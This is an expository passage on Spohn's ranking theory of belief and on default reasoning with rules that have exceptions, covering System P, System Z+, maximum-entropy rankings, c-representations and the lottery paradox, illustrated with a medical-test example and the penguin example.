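Ranks avoid the problem with conjunctions that rules out high probability as a definition of belief. If the doctor believes A and believes B, then not-A and not-B both have positive ranks. "Not both A and B" has the lower of those two ranks, which is also positive, so she believes the conjunction as well. The proof also works if belief requires a rank above 1, or above any other finite number. With a threshold of 1, the doctor is still undecided after two positive results. Spohn welcomes this freedom to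 choose a threshold because he regards ordinary belief as vague.

The minimum law can also be justified in terms of belief. Spohn points out that, given his definition of conditional ranks, the law is equivalent to requiring that someone who supposes at least one of A and B is true does not, on that supposition, disbelieve both. Huber reports a theorem of his own that extends this consistency requirement to changes of belief. By this theorem, a person's beliefs and conditional beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them, and stay that way through any finite series of experiences, if and only if her degrees of disbelief obey the laws of ranks and she updates them by the theory's rules.

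The theorem will not persuade someone who rejects the goal. The standard counterexample is an author who believes every sentence in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems reasonable. Anyone who considers her reasonable has no reason to want beliefs that obey the minimum law.

### Why addition becomes minimum

One can derive the laws of ranks from those of probability, as *Fast Belief Update Using Order-of-Magnitude Probabilities* does. Here ε is a small positive real number that will tend to 0. Suppose that the disease has probability ε³, a false positive ε², and a false negative ε. Then

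P(disease and positive) = ε³ × (1 − ε) = ε³ − ε⁴,

P(no disease and positive) = (1 − ε³) × ε² = ε² − ε⁵.

The rank of each combination is the lowest exponent in its polynomial, here 3 and 2. Multiplying two powers of ε adds their exponents, so the rank of a product of probabilities is the sum of their ranks.

The probability of a positive result is the sum of the two lines, ε² + ε³ − ε⁴ − ε⁵. When ε is 0.001, ε³ is a thousandth of ε², and the ratio shrinks further as ε approaches 0. The term with the lowest exponent determines the sum's order of magnitude, so adding probabilities corresponds to taking the minimum of their ranks. The leading terms never cancel, because probabilities cannot be negative and each leading term is therefore positive.

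Division subtracts exponents. Dividing the first line by the sum and simplifying gives

P(disease | positive) = ε / (1 + ε)²,

which has rank 1, as before. The probability of a certainty is 1, or ε⁰, which gives it rank 0. A contradiction has probability 0, which contains no power of ε at all, and the convention is to give it rank ∞.

Suppose instead that the disease had probability 5ε². Its rank would be 2, so one positive result would leave the doctor undecided, although the probability of the disease would then be close to 5/6. Two explanations can have the same rank even when one is several times as likely as the other.

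### Evidence the doctor does not fully trust

So far the doctor has treated each test result as certain. That gives rank ∞ to "the result was negative", and she could never discover that the laboratory had mixed up its samples. Spohn's general rule avoids this. Suppose that experience makes a person believe A with firmness n, so that not-A gets rank n. Her ranks conditional on A and on not-A stay as they were, and every proposition B gets the new rank

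κ′(B) = min{κ(B | A), n + κ(B | not-A)}.

Spohn illustrates the firmness n with four ways of learning the same thing, from least to most firm: reading it in a newspaper, hearing it himself, hearing it from his wife, and seeing it.

Suppose that after two positive results a nurse telephones with a third, over a bad line, and the doctor accepts "positive" with firmness 2. Given a third positive result, "no disease" has rank 3. Given a negative one, "disease" and "no disease" both have rank 0. The new rank of "no disease" is therefore min{3, 2 + 0} = 2. Her belief that the patient has the disease rises from 1 to 2, whereas a clear printed report could have raised it to 3. If the printed report then arrives and is negative, she can apply the rule again, and she ends up undecided, as she would have been if the nurse had never called.

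The rule covers three changes that the older theory treated separately: adding a belief, replacing one, and giving one up without adopting its opposite (where n is 0). Unlike the older theory, it also returns a complete ranking function each time. But n describes the outcome of the experience, so it depends partly on what the person believed before. Prakash Shenoy proposed a variant in which the number describes the evidence itself. In the medical test, this number is the 2 that each positive result adds, whatever the doctor's earlier opinion.

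### Infinite ranks for possible propositions

Spohn usually gives rank ∞ only to contradictions. Every possible proposition then has a finite rank, the subtraction in κ(B | A) always has a definite answer, and a person can suppose or learn anything possible. This is regularity for ranks. Huber notes that, unlike a regular real-valued probability function, a regular ranking function always exists, no matter how many propositions there are. (The simplest one gives every possible proposition rank 0.)

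If a possible proposition A has infinite rank, κ(B | A) becomes ∞ − ∞, and we need a convention to define it. Goldszmidt and Pearl suggest ∞ for every B, but then the person disbelieves even tautologies on the supposition of A. Huber suggests 0 for every B except a contradiction, which keeps the result a ranking function but leaves her believing only tautologies. Her earlier opinions don't guide her under either convention. If the doctor gave the disease rank ∞, no number of positive tests could change her mind, because adding to ∞ leaves it at ∞. Giving false negatives rank ∞ is also drastic, since one negative result would then rule out the disease for good, even if ten positive results followed.

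Some infinite ranks are unavoidable. In *Ranking Functions and Rankings on Languages*, Huber considers an infinite list of independent sentences p₁, p₂, p₃, …, where pᵢ has rank i + 1 and a conjunction of several has the rank of its most disbelieved member. Every consistent sentence in this language has a finite rank. If a world in which infinitely many of the pᵢ are true had a finite rank n, one of the sentences true in it would have a rank higher than n. But a sentence cannot have a higher rank than a world in which it is true, so the world must have rank ∞. Someone can therefore leave open every consistent sentence she can formulate and still have to exclude some complete possibilities.

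With infinitely many possibilities, it also matters whether the minimum law covers infinite disjunctions. If it covers only finite ones, we can give rank 1 to every non-empty finite set of tickets in the fair infinite lottery and rank 0 to every infinite set. A person with these ranks believes of each ticket that it will lose, but does not disbelieve that some ticket will win. If she learns that the winner is among the first ten, each of those ten drops to rank 0. Ordinary probabilities can produce such ranks if ticket n has probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, where ε is a real number between 0 and 1. These probabilities add up to 1, any two tickets become equally likely as ε approaches 0, and each ticket has rank 1. Huber has a similar example in which each real number has rank 1 and the whole real line has rank 0.

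The drawback is that the person's beliefs about the tickets cannot all be true, although any finite number of them can be. In Spohn's original version, the individual possibilities get their ranks first, and a proposition takes the lowest rank among its possibilities, even if there are infinitely many. This keeps her beliefs jointly consistent, but it puts every ticket in a fair lottery back at rank 0.

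### What fixes the numbers

The doctor can probably say that the disease would surprise her more than a false positive. It is less obvious why their ranks should be 3 and 2 rather than, say, 5 and 2. With the disease at 5, two positive results would leave her disbelieving it to degree 1 instead of believing it. The order of the three original ranks is the same in both cases, so order alone cannot settle what she should conclude. She could order every combination of illness and results directly, but she would then have to state the effect of each further test separately. With ranks, three numbers determine the answer for any number of tests.

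Huber argues that orderings also miss some ways in which one proposition can bear on another. Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher proposed in 2007 that a belief is independent of a proposition if it would survive learning that the proposition is false. By this definition, the doctor's belief that her patient is healthy is independent of the proposition that the first test is negative, because it survives a positive result. But the positive result weakens the belief from degree 3 to degree 1, so a second one can overturn it.

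Huber interprets the numbers by counting imagined sources of information that are independent of one another and that a person considers reliable to the smallest possible degree. She disbelieves A to degree n if it would take at least n such sources, all reporting A, to make her stop disbelieving it. Rank 3 for the disease means that it would take three such sources, and a positive test counts as much as two. Huber admits that people rarely think of their real sources this way, and treats the minimal source as a theoretical unit for measuring the reliability of real ones.

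*The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Hild and Spohn, 2008) uses a different method, which relies only on what a person would still believe after giving up certain beliefs one after another. Giving up a belief, or "contraction", lowers the ranks of all the worlds where the belief is false by the same amount, until the least disbelieved of them reaches 0. *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Spohn, 2007) presents the method in a shorter form.

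The doctor's table shows how this reveals differences. Before any test, she believes that the result will be negative and that the patient is healthy. We ask her to give up the first belief. The numbers in the positive column fall by 2, to 1 for "disease" and 0 for "no disease". Then we ask her to give up the belief that he is healthy. The two numbers for the disease, now 1 and 4, fall by 1. She now leaves open that he has the disease and will test positive, but still disbelieves that he has it and will test negative. If the test had no bearing on the disease, she would have started to leave both open at the same moment. Without our asking her for a number, her answers show that the gap between "disease" and "no disease" is smaller in the positive column (3 − 2) than in the negative one (4 − 0).

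Enough comparisons of this kind fix all her ranks up to multiplication by a positive constant. The ranks 3, 2, 1 and 6, 4, 2 describe the same doctor, but 5, 2, 1 describe a different one. Spohn compares this result with that of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who made numerical utilities acceptable by showing that a person's preferences determine them.

The method requires contractions to follow certain laws, two of which went beyond the existing literature. The first is that someone who gives up her disbelief in two logically incompatible propositions reaches the same state in either order. The second is that she also reaches that state if she first gives up her disbelief in their disjunction and then, if she still disbelieves one of them, gives that up too. Spohn finds these laws convincing, but concedes that ranking theory has shaped his intuitions about them.

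The proof also assumes that there are many propositions. For example, for every proposition of finite rank, there must be at least six mutually exclusive propositions of the same rank, but the doctor's table has only four combinations. The result gives ranks a meaning for an idealised believer, but it is not a practical way to question a doctor. It also does not make one doctor's rank 3 comparable with a colleague's unless they first agree on a common unit.

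### Ranks and accuracy

Some philosophers defend laws for degrees of belief by arguing that obeying them brings a person closer to the truth. In 1998 James M. Joyce argued that if someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, some probability function is at least as accurate in every possible world and more accurate in some. Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy adapted the idea to orderings of propositions by credibility. They penalise an ordering by 2 points for putting a falsehood above a truth and by 1 point for tying the two.

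Fitelson showed that orderings based on ranks do badly on this measure. The doctor's ranks make "the result is positive" and "the result is positive but he is healthy" equally credible, since both have rank 2 and their negations have rank 0. If he has the disease and tests positive, the first is true and the second false, so she is penalised for the tie. If she had put the first above the second, she could never have been penalised on that comparison, because the first is true whenever the second is.

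Raidl and Spohn (2020), in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, propose a different measure. A comparison is right if it puts a truth above a falsehood, wrong if it does the reverse, and neutral if it is a tie. Following William James's advice to believe truth as well as shun error, they give credit for right comparisons. An ordering should first minimise wrong comparisons in as many worlds as possible, then maximise right ones in those worlds, and then do the same for the remaining worlds. Raidl and Spohn apply this standard only among orderings that agree about individual worlds, because they see no accuracy-based reason to favour one world over another. They also discount some comparisons that belong to a pair in which at most one can be right. They prove that, with finitely many worlds, an ordering of propositions meets the standard if and only if it comes from a two-sided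 ranking function that assigns infinite rank only to contradictions.

Ordering claims by rank has an advantage even for someone who doesn't already favor ranks, because there is always at least one possible world in which none of the comparisons is wrong. An ordering based on probabilities may have no such world. If three candidates each have a one-third chance of winning an election, "she will lose" is more credible than "she will win" for each of them, so the comparison about the winner will be wrong.

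However, Raidl and Spohn acknowledge that they tailored their measure to ranking theory, and they consider the discounting rule less well motivated than the rest. They see a similar bias in the rival measure, because Fitelson and McCarthy set their penalties by a condition that refers to probabilities. They conclude that one cannot decide how to represent degrees of belief on grounds of accuracy alone. Their result answers Fitelson's objection but gives little help to someone choosing between ranks and probabilities.

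### Are ranks probabilities in disguise?

The derivation from polynomials suggests that ranks are just coarse probabilities. Wilson (2013), in *An Order of Magnitude Calculus*, defines order-of-magnitude probability functions, finds them equivalent to a slight generalisation of Spohn's functions, and uses this equivalence to give ranks a formal meaning. According to *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), ranks can also be read as the strengths of default assumptions, which a reasoner extracts from probabilities and makes unless there is reason not to.

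Spohn starts from the problem that belief can't be defined as high probability. Richard Jeffrey defended giving up talk of belief and using only probabilities, a response Spohn finds elegant but incredible. Isaac Levi kept both notions. He held that a person's full beliefs determine which possibilities have probabilities at all, and that her probabilities help determine which further beliefs she should adopt. Spohn calls his own position separatism. He develops a separate theory of belief and keeps the theory of probability alongside it.

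He has also combined ranks and probabilities in the probabilified ranking function, which gives each proposition both. The probabilities serve only to compare possibilities of the same rank. If two exclusive propositions have different ranks, their disjunction has the rank and probability of the lower-ranked one. If the ranks are equal, the disjunction keeps the rank and adds the probabilities. Suppose that the patient's disease has a common and a rare form, both of rank 3, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and that the test detects both equally well. After two positive results, the doctor believes that the patient has the disease and gives the common form a probability of 0.8, whereas ranks alone would not distinguish the two forms.

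This combination is equivalent to a sequence of probability functions, one for each rank in use, much like the lexicographic probabilities of the previous section. The laws and the update rule carry over. Huber sees an advantage over Popper functions, because conditionalizing a ranked probability yields another ranked probability, whereas conditionalizing a Popper function yields an ordinary probability function, which cannot then be conditionalized on an event to which it assigns probability zero.

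Spohn still does not accept the combination as an account of belief, because it gives an ordinary probability of 0 to every proposition with a positive rank. Believing something, even to the lowest degree, would then mean giving it probability 1. After one positive test the doctor disbelieves in the disease only to degree 1, but she would have to be willing to bet everything she owns against it.

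The polynomial reading has the same consequence if ε goes to 0. If ε is a fixed number such as 0.1, the disease has a sensible probability of about 8 per cent after one positive test and 89 per cent after two, but the minimum law holds only approximately. Neither reading gives both beliefs that are closed under conjunction and reasonable betting odds, which seems a good reason for Spohn to keep the two theories separate. He presents this position as provisional and says he would be glad if somebody taught him better.

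## Birds and penguins: reasoning from rules with exceptions

Birds normally fly, penguins are birds, and penguins normally do not fly. Someone who accepts these three rules and learns that Tweety is a bird will expect Tweety to fly. If she then learns that Tweety is a penguin, she will drop that expectation but keep all three rules. Ranks can describe this change of mind, but Spohn's theory starts from a complete ranking of possible worlds. People who say that birds normally fly have only a few default rules, so the ranking has to be derived from those rules.

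If "birds fly" means that every bird flies, then in classical logic the three rules imply that there are no penguins. Classical logic is also monotonic, which means that a new premise never removes a conclusion, so learning that Tweety is a penguin could not undo the conclusion that he flies.

### Rules as high conditional probabilities

The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out a better reading in the 1960s and 1970s, while studying ordinary English conditionals. He took "if A, then B" to mean that P(B | A) is high, and asked which further conditionals follow from a given set. Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992), state his answer as follows. A set of rules entails a new rule if for every real number ε > 0 there is a real number δ > 0 such that, whenever each rule in the set has a conditional probability of at least 1 − δ, the new rule has a conditional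 probability of at least 1 − ε. This means we can bring the new rule's probability as close to 1 as we like by bringing the probabilities of the given rules close enough to 1. The definition covers only distributions that give every rule's condition a positive probability.

Suppose that each of the three penguin rules has a conditional probability of at least 1 − δ. Then at least a share 1 − 2δ of the penguins are birds that do not fly. But flightless birds make up at most a share δ of all birds. So

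P(penguin) × (1 − 2δ) ≤ δ × P(bird),

and P(penguin | bird) is at most δ / (1 − 2δ). To keep this below 0.05, a δ of 0.04 is small enough. The rules therefore entail that birds are normally not penguins, although none of them mentions how common penguins are. "Penguins fly" does not follow from "penguins are birds" and "birds fly", because both can be nearly certain while no penguin flies, provided that penguins are rare among birds.

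All the numbers in this definition are real, and ε is an ordinary positive number that we shrink toward 0. Goldszmidt and Pearl nevertheless describe Adams's logic as based on infinitesimal probabilities. This label is common because hyperreals can replace the two-step condition on ε and δ with a single statement. In an appendix, Lehmann and Magidor accept "if A, normally B" when P(not-B | A) is infinitesimal. The sum of two infinitesimals is infinitesimal, so anyone who accepts B and C separately on this basis can also accept them together. Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl, in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1990), get the same effect from ordinary probabilities. They use a family of distributions, one for each small real ε, and accept the rule if P(B | A) tends to 1 as ε tends to 0. Adams's logic, like calculus, can be formulated with or without infinitesimals.

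### The rules of System P

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), approached the problem without probabilities. They asked which patterns of inference any sensible reasoner should accept when drawing conclusions that new information may overturn. Their central answer is System P, which has six rules:

- Reflexivity: if A, normally A.
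- Left logical equivalence: conditions that are logically equivalent have the same normal consequences.
- Right weakening: if A, normally B, and B logically implies C, then if A, normally C.
- And: if A, normally B, and if A, normally C, then if A, normally both B and C.
- Or: if A, normally C, and if B, normally C, then if A or B, normally C.
- Cautious monotonicity: if A, normally B, and if A, normally C, then if A and B, normally C.

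Under cautious monotonicity, learning something we already expected should not change our other expectations. Suppose a friend expects rain tonight and also expects a horse called Fireball to win tomorrow's race. Kraus and colleagues think we may infer that she expects Fireball to win even if it rains. The same rule lets us infer "penguins that are birds do not fly" from "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly".

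A fixed threshold for high probability breaks this rule in most distributions, except a special kind that the next section describes. If "normally" means a probability of at least 0.9, rain and a win for Fireball may each have probability 0.9 and occur together with probability 0.8. The probability of a win given rain is then 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89, which is below the threshold.

System P leaves out full monotonicity, because we must be able to withdraw the conclusion that Tweety flies when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. It also has to leave out transitivity, which would let us infer that penguins fly because penguins are birds and birds fly, and contraposition, which turns "if A, normally B" into "if not-B, normally not-A". Kraus and colleagues prove that adding either rule would restore full monotonicity.

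Adams's definition and System P agree exactly for any finite set of rules that can all be highly probable together. Lehmann and Magidor use ranks to prove the harder half of this. If a rule does not follow from the premises in System P, some ranking of worlds satisfies the premises and violates the rule. They turn this ranking into an ordinary probability distribution in which worlds of the same rank are equally likely and each rank as a whole is ε times as likely as the one before it. As ε tends to 0, the probabilities of the premises approach 1, but the probability of the rule does not.

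The agreement can fail when there are infinitely many rules. Suppose there is an endless list of propositions p₀, p₁, p₂, … in which, if any one is true, normally the next is true as well, but if the next is true, normally the earlier one is not. Each proposition is then far less likely than the one after it, so the ranks must decrease forever, starting from p₀. No finite whole number has infinitely many whole numbers below it, so p₀ must have rank ∞, which means it is impossible. Rašković, Ognjanović and Marković, in *A Probabilistic Approach to Default Reasoning* (2004), reach the same conclusion with probabilities from a number system like Wilson's, because none of its positive numbers is smaller than every power of the infinitesimal ε. The full hyperreals do contain such numbers, so there p₀ can remain possible. Nor can p₀ be proved impossible in System P, since a proof can use only finitely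 many rules. This is one of the few cases in the study of default rules where the choice between hyperreals and whole numbers matters, and the set of rules is rather artificial.

### Why one ranking is needed

System P is so cautious that it does not let us conclude that red birds fly, because someone could consistently add the rule that red birds do not. Goldszmidt and Pearl describe its conclusions as safe, meaning that no consistent addition to the rules can overturn them. Learning more about a particular bird can still change a conclusion, as it does for Tweety.

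Lehmann and Magidor want reasoners to accept a further principle, rational monotonicity. For example, if birds normally fly, and it is not the case that birds are normally not red, then red birds normally fly. Any single ranking function obeys this principle. But Lehmann and Magidor prove that the conclusions that hold in every ranking that satisfies the rules are exactly those of System P. A reasoner who wants to conclude that red birds normally fly therefore has to choose one of the many rankings that the rules allow.

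### System Z⁺ step by step

Goldszmidt and Pearl make this choice with system Z⁺, an extension of the system Z that Pearl published in 1990. Each rule has the form "if A, then B, with strength s", where s is a whole number and is 0 unless somebody says otherwise. They read the rule as a constraint on ranks:

κ(A and not-B) > κ(A and B) + s.

If a rule has strength 0, its most plausible exception must be at least one rank less plausible than the most plausible case that fits it. For a rule of strength s, the probability of an exception given A is of order ε to the power s + 1 or smaller as ε tends to 0.

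System Z⁺ adopts the ranking that satisfies the constraints and gives every world the lowest possible rank. This treats each situation as a serious possibility unless the rules forbid it. Goldszmidt and Pearl prove that exactly one such ranking exists whenever the rules are consistent. They find it by sorting the rules, which are far fewer than the worlds.

A world verifies a rule if A and B are both true in it, and breaks the rule if A is true and B is false. A set of rules "tolerates" a rule if some world verifies that rule and breaks none in the set. Take four rules, all of strength 0:

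1. Birds fly.
2. Birds have wings.
3. Penguins are birds.
4. Penguins do not fly.

The whole set tolerates the two bird rules, since a winged, flying bird that is not a penguin verifies both and breaks no rule. It does not tolerate "penguins are birds", because any penguin that is a bird breaks "birds fly" if it does not fly and "penguins do not fly" if it does. Nor does it tolerate "penguins do not fly", because a flightless penguin breaks "birds fly" if it is a bird and "penguins are birds" if it is not. Once we set the bird rules aside, the two penguin rules tolerate each other. If at some stage the remaining rules had tolerated none among them, the set would have been inconsistent, as it would be if we added "penguins fly".

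The next step is to assign each rule a priority. A rule that the whole set tolerates has a priority equal to its strength, so both bird rules get priority 0. A world that breaks no rule has rank 0. Any other world has rank 1 more than the highest priority among the rules it breaks. A flightless penguin that is a bird with wings breaks only "birds fly", so it has rank 1. The priority of a later rule is the rank of the most plausible world that verifies it, plus the rule's strength. The flightless penguin verifies both penguin rules, so each gets priority 1 + 0 = 1. A penguin that is a bird and flies breaks "penguins do not fly", so it has rank 2.

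Given that Tweety is a penguin, not flying is one rank more plausible than flying, so we conclude that he does not fly. (In their worked example, Goldszmidt and Pearl forget to add the 1 when they convert priorities to ranks, which lowers both ranks by one and leaves the conclusion unchanged.) We can now conclude that red birds fly, because no rule mentions colour and a red bird gets the same rank as any other. If we add the rule that flying animals are normally airborne, we can also conclude that birds are normally airborne, which does not follow in System P.

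Strengths cannot reverse the order between a general rule and a more specific one. If the strength of "birds fly" is raised to 5, its priority also becomes 5. The flightless penguin then moves to rank 6, so the penguin rules get priority 6 and the flying penguin gets rank 7. Flying is still one rank less plausible for a penguin than not flying. Strengths matter when neither rule is more specific. Richard Nixon, for example, was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, system Z⁺ follows the stronger rule, and if the two are equally strong it leaves open whether he was a pacifist.

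### How much computing it takes

A set of 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds, too many to rank one at a time. Goldszmidt and Pearl instead measure the work by the number of satisfiability tests, each of which checks whether any assignment of truth values makes a given formula true. With n rules, checking consistency takes on the order of n² tests, and setting the priorities takes on the order of n² log n. Goldszmidt and Pearl had earlier conjectured that setting the priorities would take exponentially many.

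When rules differ in strength, the order in which one fixes their priorities matters. The procedure settles one rule at a time, always the one with the lowest priority so far. In one example, settling all the tolerated rules together gives a rule a priority of 36 when 3 would be enough.

After that, finding the rank of a proposition takes only about log n satisfiability tests. We sort the rules by priority and test whether the proposition can be true while every rule in the upper half holds. If it can, we include some lower-priority rules and test again. If it cannot, we drop some of the weaker rules and test again. With 1,000 rules, about ten tests are enough. Each test can itself be hard, since no known method solves satisfiability quickly in every case. For Horn rules, however, fast tests exist and the whole procedure runs in polynomial time. Horn rules combine any number of positive conditions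 with at most one positive conclusion, so "if it is a penguin, it is a bird" and "penguins do not fly" both qualify.

### Penguins lose their wings

The lowest ranking has a serious defect. Once penguins are exceptional in one respect, they inherit nothing else from birds by default. For example, we cannot conclude that penguins have wings. A flightless winged penguin breaks only "birds fly" and has rank 1. A flightless wingless penguin also breaks "birds have wings", but both rules have priority 0 and only the highest priority among the broken rules counts, so it has rank 1 too. The same goes for beaks and eggs.

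Lehmann and Magidor's rational closure also has this defect, and Goldszmidt and Pearl showed that it is equivalent to their own system with all strengths set to 0. Lehmann and Magidor knew of the problem and partly defended the result. Suppose that most Swedes are tall and fair, and that we are about to meet Jon, a short Swede. Rational closure gives us no expectation about his hair. They argue that if we later learn that short Swedes are mostly fair, we can add a rule. But if the system had inferred that Jon is fair and we then learned that only half of short Swedes are, we could not remove the inference, because our rules can state only what is normal and "short Swedes are normally not fair" would be false.

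That is a fair point about a language that cannot express doubt, but it is a poor reason not to infer that penguins have wings. Without such inferences, somebody would have to repeat every ordinary fact about birds for each exceptional kind of bird. Lehmann and Magidor themselves left open the search for a system that keeps all the conclusions of rational closure and allows more inheritance.

Giving the rules different strengths partly solves this problem. If "birds have wings" is stronger than "birds fly", a wingless penguin gets a higher rank than a winged one, so we can again conclude that penguins have wings. But Goldszmidt and Pearl point out that we would also like to conclude from the rules that wingless birds fly, since they are exceptional only in lacking wings. That would require "birds fly" to be the stronger rule, so no choice of strengths gives both conclusions.

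### Adding penalties

This problem arises from counting only the worst broken rule, so one remedy is to count every broken rule. Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl derived such a ranking from the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ P(w) log P(w), summed over all worlds w, and is greatest when the probability is spread evenly. Choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that satisfy the rules means assuming no connections between propositions except those the rules require.

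For each small ε, they choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that give every rule a conditional probability of at least 1 − ε, then let ε tend to 0. In this limit, a world's probability is proportional to a product with one factor for each rule the world breaks, and each factor is of the order of ε raised to a whole-number weight. The rank of a world is therefore the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks.

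For the penguin rules the weights are easy to find. The weight of a rule is 1 more than the lowest total for any world that verifies it. A normal bird breaks nothing, so the two bird rules have weight 1. The best penguin is a winged, flightless bird, which breaks "birds fly" and has a total of 1, and so the two penguin rules have weight 2. The two methods rank penguins that are birds as follows:

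| Penguin | Rules it breaks | Rank by highest priority | Rank by sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flightless, winged | Birds fly | 1 | 1 |
| Flightless, wingless | Birds fly; birds have wings | 1 | 2 |
| Flying, winged | Penguins do not fly | 2 | 2 |
| Flying, wingless | Penguins do not fly; birds have wings | 2 | 3 |

With sums, a penguin without wings is still less probable than one with wings, so we can conclude that penguins have wings. *Default reasoning using maximum entropy and variable strength defaults*, a thesis on the same approach, finds that it handles the standard test cases for default reasoning appropriately and argues for it as a general theory.

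The computing is harder, though. The simple recipe for the weights works if each rule can fail without any other rule failing. In 1990 Goldszmidt and colleagues had no general procedure for other cases, because redundant rules can lead the equations to false solutions. Even when the weights are known, answering a question means finding the combination of broken rules with the lowest total weight. That problem is NP-complete even for Horn rules, so no fast general method is known. System Z⁺ needs only to find the highest broken priority, so a binary search is enough.

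Sums also depend on how the rules are worded. Suppose the rules are "normally the lamp is not broken" and "normally the heater is not broken", and we learn that at least one of them is broken. Two failures give a larger sum than one, so we conclude that only one is broken. If we had instead written the single rule "normally neither is broken", one failure would give the same sum as two, and we could not draw that conclusion. System P treats the two versions as equivalent. Goldszmidt and colleagues concede that this sensitivity goes against a basic convention of logic, but suggest that it may be useful, since a speaker who states two rules may mean that the two things are independent.

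Rules about causes are a more serious problem. In the Yale shooting problem, somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. Guns normally stay loaded and living people normally stay alive, but a shot from a loaded gun normally kills. Either the man dies, which breaks the rule about staying alive, or the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait, which breaks the rule about staying loaded. Both stories have the same total penalty, so adding up penalties is not enough to conclude that the man is dead. We know he is dead because we know which events cause which, and the weights do not include that information.

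Hector Geffner and Craig Boutilier kept priorities but changed how worlds are compared. Geffner compared two worlds by the highest-priority rules that only one of them breaks, and Boutilier let lower priorities settle ties. Both methods always prefer a world that breaks only some of the rules another world breaks, so both conclude that penguins have wings. According to Goldszmidt and Pearl, Geffner's method corrects many faults of both system Z and maximum entropy but may require too much computation to be practical, and there are still counterexamples to Boutilier's.

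### Penalties without entropy

Gabriele Kern-Isberner's 2001 book on conditionals developed the c-representation, a more general kind of ranking that adds penalties without requiring maximum entropy. It gives each rule a whole-number penalty and ranks a world by the sum of the penalties for the rules it breaks. The penalties can take any values for which the resulting ranking satisfies all the rules.

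Penguins have wings in every c-representation of the four rules. Let f, b and n be the penalties for violating "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly". For "penguins are birds" to hold, b must exceed the smaller of f and n. For "penguins do not fly" to hold, n must exceed the smaller of f and b. If f were at least as large as n, the first condition would make b greater than n, and the second condition would then fail. So f is smaller than n, and by the same reasoning smaller than b. The most plausible penguin is therefore a flightless, winged bird with rank f. A wingless penguin that is a bird has the penalty for violating "birds have wings" added to f or n, and one that is not a bird has rank at least b, so both have ranks greater than f. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the maximum-entropy choice of penalties 1, 1, 2 and 2.

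Recent work extends these methods beyond the simple propositions for which they were first stated. *Semantic Bridges Between First Order c-Representations and Cost-Based Semantics* (2025) adapts c-representations to a description logic, a formal language for classes, individuals and the relations between them, and treats "birds normally fly" as a conditional that applies to any individual. It connects c-representations with cost-based semantics, which also attaches costs to interpretations of a set of statements. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025), which cites both system Z and Kern-Isberner's book, adds conditionals to answer set programming, in which the programmer describes a problem by rules and a solver searches for solutions. *Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) applies the postulates of Kraus and colleagues to a method for organising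 objects by the attributes they share. Its ranked models use whole numbers and infinity, as Spohn's do, and must have no empty rank between 0 and the highest finite rank.

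## The million-ticket lottery: ordinary probabilities that behave like ranks

The simplest way to read "birds normally fly" is to pick a threshold, such as 0.99, and accept the rule if at least that share of birds fly. The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961, is a problem for every such threshold. Spohn dates the start of a new stage of formal epistemology to this paradox.

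A fair lottery has a million tickets, and exactly one will win. Each ticket loses with probability 0.999999. Someone who believes every statement with a probability of at least 0.99 therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose. If her beliefs are closed under deduction (she believes whatever follows from them), she also believes that no ticket will win, even though she knows that one will.

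Raising the threshold does not remove the contradiction. If the threshold is 1 − ε, a fair lottery with 1/ε tickets (rounded up) produces it again, as *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) points out. A threshold of exactly 1 avoids it, but then the agent believes only what she is certain of.

Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, presents the paradox as a clash of three principles. It is rational to believe what is sufficiently probable, it is rational to believe the conjunction of any two things one rationally believes, and it is never rational to believe an explicit contradiction. Kyburg rejected the second principle. If a person tries to keep all three by accepting probable propositions one at a time and stopping before they become inconsistent, her beliefs depend on the order in which she considers the tickets. If she starts from ticket 1, she accepts that each of the first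 999,999 will lose and concludes that the last one will win.

### Ranks in a lottery

Ranks avoid the contradiction because the person does not believe of any ticket in a fair lottery that it will lose. Some ticket will win, so the disjunction of all the tickets has rank 0. By the minimum law, at least one ticket then has rank 0, and because the lottery is fair, they all do. So the person does not even believe that the winner is among the first 999,999 tickets.

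Someone who gives each ticket rank 6 because its chance of winning is 10⁻⁶ makes a mistake. The minimum law then gives rank 6 to "some ticket wins", so she firmly disbelieves something she knows to be true. She could give rank 6 to ticket 7 alone, but only by treating it differently from the others.

Many people would say that their ticket is going to lose, but ranks do not allow for that belief. Ranks also treat a two-ticket lottery exactly like a million-ticket one. Spohn finds this tolerable because people also have probabilities, which they can use to decide what a ticket is worth.

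An infinite lottery avoids the problem only if the minimum law covers just finite disjunctions, and even then, as we saw, the person's beliefs about the tickets cannot all be true together. Restricting the law this way doesn't help with real lotteries, which have finitely many tickets.

### Big-stepped probabilities

In the 1990s Paul Snow, and then Salem Benferhat, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, looked for ordinary probability distributions in which the paradox cannot arise. Snow called them atomic bound systems, and the other three called them big-stepped probabilities. In such a distribution, finitely many states have distinct positive probabilities, and each state is more probable than all the less probable states combined.

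Suppose a parcel arrives today with probability 0.6, tomorrow with probability 0.3, the day after with probability 0.07, later still with probability 0.02, and never with probability 0.01. Each of the first four probabilities exceeds the sum of those after it, since 0.6 exceeds 0.4, 0.3 exceeds 0.1, 0.07 exceeds 0.03, and 0.02 exceeds 0.01.

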